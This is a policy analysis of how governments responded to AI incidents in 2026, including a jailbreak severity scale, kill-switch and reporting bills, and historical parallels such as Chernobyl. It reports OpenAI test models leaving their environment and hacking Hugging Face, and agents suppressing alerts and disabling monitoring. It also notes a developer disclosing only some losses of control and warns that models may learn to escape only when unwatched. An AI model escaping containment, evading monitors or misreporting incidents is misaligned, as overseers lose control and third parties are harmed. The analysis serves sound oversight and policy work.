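The two sides disagreed over whether the jailbreak was serious or narrow, and they had no agreed way to measure its severity. Anthropic has since published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for merely informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results.

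| What the reviewer scores | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Output speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find | Already public |

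If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

This builds the added-risk standard into the scale. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would also score zero, however easily people could repeat it. A government that preferred the capability standard would not accept a scale that can stop at the first question. The draft does let reviewers raise a score, for example when a developer has no quick fix, but never lower it. Its main weakness is that the developer knows most about its own model and has the most to lose from a high score. An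 independent body could apply the same questions, which would make the results more useful to a government deciding whether to act.

### Reactions abroad

Foreign politicians mostly treated the shutdown as a lesson about dependence. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, used the episode to argue that Britain should build more of its own AI capacity. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's CSET, told the *Financial Times* that export controls were badly suited to the problem because they kept out allied governments just when those governments were supposed to be using the models for defense.

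Some observers thought foreign developers responded even faster than politicians. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point to three releases and write that "none of this was coincidence". The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model a day later. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

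The order cannot have caused Z.ai to build GLM-5.2. Training a model of that kind takes weeks or months, and testing takes longer still. Rio's developers started from an existing Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen. Building on an existing model is much quicker, but two days would still be very little time. At most, the order could have affected when these developers released their models and how they advertised them. Sakana's slogan clearly refers to export controls.

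The timing of the first two releases is also weak evidence, because developers publish models so often. If developers outside the United States release an average of one notable open model a week, at random times, the chance of at least one release in the two days after any given event is about one in four. Release schedules drawn up before June 12 would show whether a developer had changed either date.

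Graylin and Rosenwasser's claim that the order damaged trust is better supported. They also report that in late 2024 Chinese open models had less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, and that in 2026 they had about 61% of usage among the top models. The order was issued less than three weeks before they wrote, so most of that growth must have come before it.

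The satellite controls took years to push European manufacturers away from American parts, and stayed in force throughout. A company can change AI models far faster than a manufacturer can redesign a satellite, so Anthropic could lose customers even in a short shutdown. Those customers can also switch back just as easily. Data on what foreign customers spent before and after June would be much better evidence of whether they left than other developers' announcements.

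### From the order to a secret review framework

While Fable was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and started with 20 partners. In a memo quoted by Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was approving access "customer by customer".

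After further testing by CAISI, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had approved the release. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two models for refusing a similar request. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. But OpenAI had reportedly been discussing the release with officials since before the Anthropic order, so it might have accepted some limits anyway.

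The administration said it had finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, but it did not publish it. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), it also did not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. On August 4, officials went through the framework with representatives of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting, says the framework covers only closed models, not those that anyone can download. The level of hacking ability at which a model becomes "covered" is classified, and no single office is in charge.

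There are some good reasons for secrecy. A published test could tell attackers which abilities the government fears most, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. These reasons apply to the test questions, but much less to the procedure, such as how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge the result. Developers cannot plan for rules they have not seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that groups on the left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. Five Democratic senators had also asked for the evaluation criteria and the basis of the June order.

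The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. It was unclear which models it covered and whether American developers could still share them with foreign governments. Anthropic had said on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

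## Reporting duties and shutdown powers after accidents: Chernobyl and the Hugging Face intrusion

On July 11, 2026, eleven days after the US government lifted its order against Anthropic's models, AI models that OpenAI was testing began to break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An export control could not have stopped them, because OpenAI was running them for its own research and had not sent them to anyone. Reporting duties and shutdown powers suit such accidents better. A reporting duty requires the operator of a dangerous technology to tell the authorities when something goes wrong, and a shutdown power lets officials order the operator to stop. Governments agreed on an international reporting duty for nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Members of the US Congress proposed both for AI two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the intrusion,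 but neither had become law by the end of November.

### What a report or a shutdown can do

Export controls keep a technology away from certain buyers, so they do not help when a legitimate owner has an accident with it. Prompt reports of an accident let people protect themselves while the danger lasts. For example, a company that learns which passwords an intruder has stolen can cancel them within minutes. Reports also let other operators look for the same fault, and a regulator who is told of every near miss can see patterns that a single operator would not.

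A shutdown power can end ongoing harm, but only if somebody notices the harm in time and the operator still controls the machine. The June order against Anthropic worked as a shutdown only because the company could not check its users' nationality. If it could have, it would have kept both models running for Americans.

### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

Early on April 26, 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. Soviet officials evacuated the nearest town the next afternoon but did not tell foreign governments. On the morning of April 28, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometers away. Swedish officials ruled out a leak at their own plant and worked out from the wind that the radiation came from the Soviet Union. When they asked Soviet officials about it, the officials at first denied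 knowing of an accident. That evening Soviet television read a statement of a few sentences. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not speak publicly about the accident until May 14.

The delay was dangerous because the reactor had released radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Taking ordinary iodine can block the thyroid from absorbing the radioactive kind, but it works well only before exposure or within hours of it. Polish scientists detected the cloud themselves, and Poland gave iodine to more than ten million children, starting on April 29. Many Soviet children kept drinking contaminated milk, and thousands later developed thyroid cancer.

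Experts from the member governments of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) drafted two conventions in about four weeks that summer. They could work that fast because the agency had published voluntary guidelines on the same subjects in 1984 and 1985. The members adopted both conventions on September 26, 1986, five months after the explosion.

The first, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The government concerned must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the agency. It must report the time, place and nature of the accident, then what it knows about the cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. The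 second convention lets a country ask for help through the IAEA. Brazil did so in 1987, after scrap collectors in Goiânia broke open a radioactive source from an abandoned clinic.

The government that had the accident decides whether it is serious enough to report, and the reporting convention sets no penalty for failing to do so. It also sets no safety requirements for reactors. Many governments regarded reactor safety as their own business, and countries did not agree on the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994. Its members must have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. They must also report on their plants' safety every three years for other members to review, but this convention has no penalties either.

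In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale to tell the public quickly how bad an event is. The scale runs from 1 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and 4 to 7 are accidents. The scale served as a precedent for others, such as the one Anthropic drafted for jailbreaks.

### How well governments have kept the duty

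Japan told the IAEA about trouble at the Fukushima Daiichi plant on March 11, 2011, the day an earthquake and tsunami struck it. This was far better than Soviet reporting after Chernobyl, but Japan then provided little information. The IAEA's director, Yukiya Amano, complained that he needed more detail and flew to Tokyo within a week. In April the plant's operator released more than 10,000 tons of slightly contaminated water into the sea, and South Korea protested that it had not received proper warning.

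The severity scale did not work as intended either. Japanese officials first rated the accident at level 4, raised it to 5 a week later, and to 7, the same as Chernobyl, only after a month. They had too little data in the first days to do much better, but people living nearby needed to know the severity then. Governments later widened the IAEA's role in emergencies so that it could publish its own analysis of what might happen next, instead of mainly passing on what the affected country told it.

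A smaller release in 2017 was a harder test of the duty to report. That autumn, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope produced in nuclear fuel, but no government reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses fuel, but Russia denied the plant was responsible. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to harm anyone, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if Mayak was the source.

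The duty to report has therefore worked best when the government was willing to report and the accident was too large to hide. In both 1986 and 2017, other countries found out through their own detectors.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

The think tank memo *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) calls the July intrusion the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish on their own. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public that week, and a more capable model it had not released. It had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full abilities. Nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. They left their test environment around July 9, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and attacked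 it from July 11 to 13.

The attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions. California's attorney general says there were about 700 AI agents, or separately running copies of the models, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets but had not altered the models and data it hosts for the public. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agents also compromised a customer of another technology company, Modal.

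Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not find evidence that its models had escaped until July 18 or 19, and announced its role on July 21. As with Chernobyl, the first public report came from a place the harm had reached. But Soviet officials knew about the explosion and kept quiet, while OpenAI apparently did not know about the escape. A reporting deadline usually starts when the operator becomes aware of an incident, so it would not have made OpenAI report earlier, though better monitoring might have.

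On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Federal law did not require either developer to disclose what had happened.

### Did any law require a report?

Three American states have passed laws on incidents involving the most advanced models, known as "frontier" models. Covino and colleagues conclude that the intrusion probably fell below the reporting thresholds of all three. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another part of the definition covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The intrusion, which opened five datasets, did far less harm than that.

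SB 53 has one more reporting trigger that might have applied. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A prosecutor could argue that the escape met this condition, since OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that the models were only looking for answers to a test.

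New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, and Illinois's governor signed his state's law only five days before the attack on Hugging Face. Covino and colleagues note that even when these laws require a report, a developer has to provide little more than a summary.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering the case. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act limits the term to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But OpenAI has also signed a voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and the intrusion seems to be one. OpenAI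 could still argue that the harm was not serious enough for the Act itself, or that the Act does not apply to an unreleased model. The European Commission gained the power to fine such providers only on August 2, 2026, three weeks after the attack.

Lawmakers writing any of these rules must decide which incidents have to be reported. If they require reports only after serious harm, officials will not hear about the near misses that could help them prevent it. If they require a report whenever a model does something unexpected, officials could receive thousands of trivial reports. A reasonable middle course would be to require a report whenever a model enters someone else's systems without permission, even if it does no damage.

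### Two bills introduced on the same day

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The posted draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated July 13. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* points out that that date was three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The sponsors later cited the intrusion as a reason for a bill they had already written. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Lieu also cited the White House's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

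The bill covers an AI system if training it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would exclude a new model for its first year, although the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could change the definition by rule.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off particular users and shut it down entirely. They would also have to report "covered incidents" to DHS within 15 days. These include interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

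Once DHS decided that such an incident had happened, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records and warn its users. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. No answer from DHS within five days would count as a refusal, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

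Rep. Ted Lieu's bill counts incidents only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face intrusion began in a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) observes. One of the two models had not been available to anyone, so the bill might not cover it. The text does not settle whether a test ends when the models leave the controlled environment, as Lieu could argue. The exclusion made sense before July, when people could assume that a model's actions in a test would not affect anything outside it.

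The second bill, the FRONTIER Act, came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and grew out of a much longer draft they had released in June. Its posted text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is dated July 22, the day after OpenAI's announcement. One cosponsor, Erin Houchin, cited the escape in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The bill covers every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. Its list of critical safety incidents closely resembles California's, but it counts loss of control even when no one is injured.

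*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. It gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft. The commentary still calls for Congress to define "loss of control" so that a developer cannot dispute what counts. It also warns that models trained not to attempt escapes may learn to attempt them only when nobody is watching, which would reduce the number of reports without reducing the danger.

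| Rule | Does an escape that injures nobody count? | Deadline | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | 15 days | In force |
| EU code of practice | Probably, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | In use, voluntary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unclear if it begins in a test | 15 days | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably | 72 hours | In committee |

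The FRONTIER Act also contains a shutdown power, with more limits on its use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing and lift it once the risk had passed. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

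The thresholds for a catastrophic risk are the same as in California's law. The intrusion would therefore have led to a report under the FRONTIER Act, but officials could have ordered a shutdown only if they judged that something far worse was imminent. They might have struggled to find out whether it was. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill gives officials no power to demand documents or testimony, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would let DHS issue subpoenas.

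### Congress after July

On August 10, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, joined colleagues in a letter asking OpenAI to disclose more about the escape. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* reports that he also wanted the bill to specify how developers must contain models during tests, and hoped a committee would consider it in September. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry and sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by October 1, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

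The bills did not advance. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September the chance of legislation before the November elections had almost gone. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that in September the Senate blocked Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would also have required a shutdown mechanism. A bipartisan group of senators was negotiating another safety bill, but LaCasse reports that their main motive was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned of human extinction. By then the intrusion was two months old, and other events were also drawing attention.

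The House voted 216 to 212 to pass a defense bill that would create a system for reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon. The reporting system needed no agreement with AI companies or state governments, and it was part of a bill that Congress takes up every year.

The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is whether it should override state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, and Trahan's office named the California, Illinois and New York laws as the targets. Developers would have one set of rules instead of several. But *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that if a court later struck down the federal reporting duty, the ban on state rules could survive, leaving nothing to replace the federal duty. On November 19 Trahan's office published a summary of a revision that would keep state laws where they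 are more protective, but no new bill text had followed a week later.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before new members take their seats in January 2027. If that fails, the bill's prospects may improve in the new Congress, since Democrats won both chambers and House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. President Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, though Giella notes that AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

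### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two existing general laws. One bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The other concerns public nuisances, which are activities that interfere with rights a whole community shares, such as a factory polluting a river.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised the public secure and closely watched tests while knowing that its test environment had flaws, and that it missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases with health information. These allegations have not been tested at trial.

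OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. The two counts may use different definitions, since an agent reaching one forbidden website is much less serious than an attack on a company. But without a reporting duty, OpenAI could choose which incidents to publish. Attorney General Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with blog posts and redacted messages.

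OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out his company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic's disclosure of July 30 gives some support to his point that other developers have identified the problem, but it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

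The state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and to take away profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation. If a court counted only the 80 losses of control as violations, these penalties would total $400,000, so the court orders would matter far more to the company. A trial could also reveal internal records that no reporting law covers.

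The lawsuit may discourage other companies from being open, because Bonta relies partly on what OpenAI admitted. To address this problem, aviation regulators usually spare pilots from punishment if they promptly report their own near misses, while separate investigators with subpoena powers examine crashes. Neither House bill clearly offers AI developers similar protection, though the AI Kill Switch Act would keep reports out of public records and treat voluntary disclosure of a violation as a reason for a smaller penalty.

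### Should officials be able to switch off a model?

The June order gave critics an example of how an administration might abuse a shutdown power, because it applied to a company that was fighting the Pentagon in court. The AI Kill Switch Act could raise similar suspicions, because models often pursue goals their developers did not intend, mostly in trivial ways, and a hostile official could call one of these incidents a loss of control. The requirement that the response be proportionate would help, but the company would have to comply with an order before it could contest it.

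Supporters can reply that the government already shut down two models without such a law or a hearing. A statute could require evidence and set time limits, as the FRONTIER Act does. That bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It would not necessarily prevent another order like the one in June, since officials could cite ordinary national security grounds instead.

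Foreign governments have their own reason to worry, because their hospitals and companies use American models. Politico cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" in US technology. Lieu and Moran introduced a bill with that name the next day.

Security specialists fear losing their tools in the middle of an attack. Hugging Face reported that the safeguards on leading commercial models hindered its defense in July, and it contained the intrusion with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. Shutting down a popular American model could leave many other defenders in the same position. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this risk by letting DHS suspend a single account or type of use, and it directs DHS to consider slowing the service or restoring an earlier version. Covino and colleagues also want the government to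 guarantee operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models. Shutting down an unreleased model, such as one of the two involved in July, would not deprive outside defenders of a tool.

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, makes a more basic objection. Giella quotes him as saying that AI models do not yet "autonomously grab computers" and become impossible to shut down, and he would prefer mandatory monitoring. The July timeline supports that preference. Hugging Face had stopped the attack by July 13, and OpenAI found evidence of the escape at least five days later, so a shutdown switch would have been useless to anyone who relied on OpenAI to notice the escape. But monitoring can also fail. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

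A shutdown order can also stop only the copies that a company runs itself. DHS could have told OpenAI to turn off GPT-5.6 Sol, but no order could turn off every copy of GLM-5.2, because people around the world have already downloaded it.

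## Why some responses lasted and others were reversed

Government responses to dramatic incidents have lasted from 18 days to half a century. The table compares 12 of them, including a security program that the United States set up for chemical plants after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Times run from the day the event became public or, for the two Anthropic models, from their release.

| Response | Time from event to rule | Instrument | Countries | Legal form | Still in force? | Applied? | Still has its intended effect? |
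|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, after India's 1974 test | 18 months; 18 years for dual-use goods | Common export lists | 7 at first, now 48 | Non-binding guidelines | Yes | Yes, but members share less | Probably delays weapons programs |
| Australia Group, after Iraq's chemical attacks | 15 months | Common export lists | 15 at first, now 42 and the EU | Informal arrangement | Yes | Yes | Probably slows purchases |
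| Accident notification, after Chernobyl | 5 months | Duty to report | Over 100 | Treaty | Yes | Unevenly | Mainly for accidents too large to hide |
| Japan's export law, after the Toshiba affair | 6 months | Heavier penalties | 1 | Statute | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Satellite licensing, after a 1996 rocket crash | 32 months | Munitions licenses | 1 | Statute | Mostly reversed in 2013–2014 | Yes, until then | Slowed China, but probably cost American sales |
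| Ammonium nitrate sales, after the Oklahoma City bombing | Over 12 years | Checks on buyers | 1 | Statute without a final rule | Yes | No | No |
| Pathogen laboratories, after the anthrax letters | 1 to 9 months | Registration and vetting | 1 | Statutes and regulations | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Pathogen research, after the 2011 bird flu experiments | About 6 months | Grant conditions | 1 | Executive policy | In its fifth version | Partly, pending guidance | Disputed |
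| Chemical plants, after September 11 | Over 5 years | Security plans and vetting | 1 | Temporary statute and regulations | Lapsed in 2023 | Yes, until then | No |
| Hacking tools, after the 2011 spyware discoveries | 33 months; 10 years in the US | Export licenses | 42 | Agreed list, put into national law | Yes, reworded in 2017 | Yes | Partly; Israel has approved spyware exports |
| Two Anthropic models, after a jailbreak | 3 days | "Is informed" letter | 1 | Agency order | Withdrawn after 18 days | Yes, until then | Disputed |
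| Remote use of chips, after the Nvidia resignation | 4 days | Chip licenses | 1 | Interim final rule | Yes | Too early to say | Too early to say |

The responses that lasted were not consistently faster or slower than the others. Governments agreed on the nuclear accident convention in five months, and Congress passed its first law within weeks of the anthrax letters. Both are still in force. Congress took more than 12 years to regulate ammonium nitrate, and officials have never applied the law.

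Making a response legally binding does not guarantee that it will last either. The nuclear guidelines are not legally binding, yet they have outlasted most of the satellite statute. Legal form matters mainly because it determines who can reverse a response. The Commerce Department could withdraw its letter to Anthropic at any time, and a president can replace grant conditions. Only Congress could loosen the satellite law, and every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group has to agree before the group drops an item from its lists. Responses have tended to last longer when more people had to agree to reverse them, whether or not they were good policy.

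### Patashnik's account of why reforms survive

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows American reforms after Congress passed them and public attention moved on. Patashnik, a political scientist, calls a reform sustainable if its structure lasts and its core principles still guide how it adapts under pressure, which is a stricter standard than remaining law.

Several of his six cases failed it. In 1986 Congress abolished dozens of tax breaks in return for lower rates. *Reinventing Reform*, Kamarck's review of the book, notes that a presidential panel counted more than 15,000 later changes to the tax code by 2005, many of which undid parts of the reform. Congress cut farm subsidies in 1996 but had restored much of the money by 2002, after crop prices fell. A 1988 expansion of Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, collapsed almost at once because wealthier retirees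 objected to paying for coverage they already had.

Airline deregulation lasted, and so did a system for trading permits to emit the pollution that causes acid rain. Patashnik argues that reforms last when they change the politics around them. After Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and routes, airlines that wanted the old system back had no regulator left to lobby.

In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he says that a durable policy creates groups with a stake in it and leads companies or consumers to make investments they cannot easily reverse. It also divides its opponents or removes the institutions they relied on. He expects trouble when a policy spreads its benefits thinly but imposes large, immediate losses on a few groups.

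Export controls fit that warning closely. A control that delays a foreign missile program by two years makes everyone slightly safer, but few people notice, while a company that loses an order because of it knows exactly how much it lost. Even so, most of the controls in the table are still in force.

However, the fact that a control is still in force may need little explanation. Patashnik cites research finding that an American federal program has a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially in each year of its first decade, which implies that between a third and two-fifths of programs would do so within ten years. But only about 15% end within 20 years. Six of the responses in the table began more than 20 years ago, and five are still in force, about what the 15% figure would predict. The comparison is rough, since many federal programs hand out money and some of these controls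 are international. But it suggests that it is harder to explain why some controls are still applied and still work.

### Few suppliers and many partners

A control should work for longer when few countries make the item, because a buyer refused by one seller needs to find another. The best support for this is France's agreement not to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant. Few countries sold such plants, and Pakistan did not start its first reactor for making weapons plutonium until 1998.

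The controls on American satellites fit this explanation least well. The main suppliers were American and European, but European governments did not adopt the American rule, and some European companies redesigned their products to avoid American parts. Having few suppliers makes an agreement easier to reach but helps little without one. A control can also increase the number of suppliers.

When more countries adopt a control, buyers have fewer alternative suppliers. A shared control is also harder to abandon if the countries decide by consensus. The clearest example is the Australia Group, which has grown from 15 countries to 42. It kept working after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, when members could have argued that a treaty with inspectors made their informal group unnecessary.

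Yet the American rules on pathogen laboratories have lasted a quarter of a century without any partner countries. They regulate who may possess pathogens in the United States, so a laboratory in Ohio cannot avoid them by ordering from Germany. Partners seem to matter most when a foreign buyer could get the controlled item from another country.

Requiring consensus also makes mistakes slower to correct. After American researchers objected to the 2013 wording on hacking tools, the Wassenaar Arrangement took more than two years to change it, because every member had to agree. A single government could have corrected its own rule in a few months.

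### Narrow lists

A narrow list burdens fewer legitimate users, so fewer of them press for its repeal. Regular updates keep it from covering goods that anyone can buy. The strongest evidence that narrowness helps comes from hacking-tool controls, because the United States tried to control the same technology twice. Its broad 2015 draft lasted two months. The narrower rule took effect in 2022, after Wassenaar had reworded its entry, and remains in force. Other things also changed between the two attempts, including public knowledge of spyware, but the attempts are still far more alike than controls on different technologies, such as hacking tools and satellites.

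The nuclear trigger list is the strongest evidence against keeping controls narrow. The guidelines based on it have been in force since the 1970s, but the list did not cover the ordinary industrial goods that Pakistan bought for its centrifuges. A list can be narrow enough to keep everyone's support and still miss what a weapons program needs. Updating the list would have solved this only if the members had been willing to add items as well as remove them.

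### Rules that match the cause

A rule aimed at what went wrong should be easier to defend later, because people can see it working when something similar happens. The clearest example is the convention adopted after Chernobyl. Soviet silence about the accident had put people in other countries at risk, so governments created a duty to report. In 2011 Japan told the IAEA about the accident at Fukushima on the first day, though it might well have done so without a treaty.

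But a rule can last even if it would not have prevented the incident that prompted it. The vetting that Congress required after the anthrax letters would probably have cleared Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect. The rules stayed in place after the FBI's finding because they also guarded against outsiders, so Congress had no strong reason to repeal them.

A good match with the cause therefore says more about whether a rule is worth keeping than about whether a government will keep it.

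### Groups that gain from a rule

The satellite controls fit Patashnik's theory well. State Department officials and critics of China gained from the law, while the satellite companies that lost from it were too few and divided to overturn it. The law also took away the president's power to loosen the controls, which the companies might have persuaded him to use.

The chemical plant program had organized supporters too, but it did not last. Starting in 2007, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) required companies to report dangerous chemicals they held above certain amounts. Plants it judged high-risk had to write security plans that met 18 standards and have their staff checked against the government's terrorist watchlist. Each plant could choose how to meet the standards, since the department did not require particular fences or cameras.

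Congress had extended the program four times, according to the trade publication HSToday, and the national association of chemical distributors urged it to do so again. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another two years. But opponents blocked a motion to consider the bill in the Senate, senators left for their summer break and the program lapsed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul had argued that the program burdened businesses and duplicated other agencies' work. Government auditors had found some duplication in 2021, but they had also found that some plants exempt from the program were not covered by comparable rules.

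The lapse had lasting effects. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that plants can no longer check their staff for links to terrorism, because private companies have no access to the watchlist. Government staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. If Congress revived the program now, the department would have to rebuild much of it.

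Patashnik could reply that the program's supporters wanted it but did not depend on it. Most plants could run without it, whereas a new airline in the 1980s needed deregulation to stay in business. That distinction is fair, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction, because before the Senate blocked the bill, most observers would probably have counted an almost unanimous House vote and a friendly industry as strong support.

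### Review dates and expiry dates

A review clause requires officials to reconsider a rule but leaves it in force, while a sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. The two often appear together, but they can have opposite effects on how long a rule lasts.

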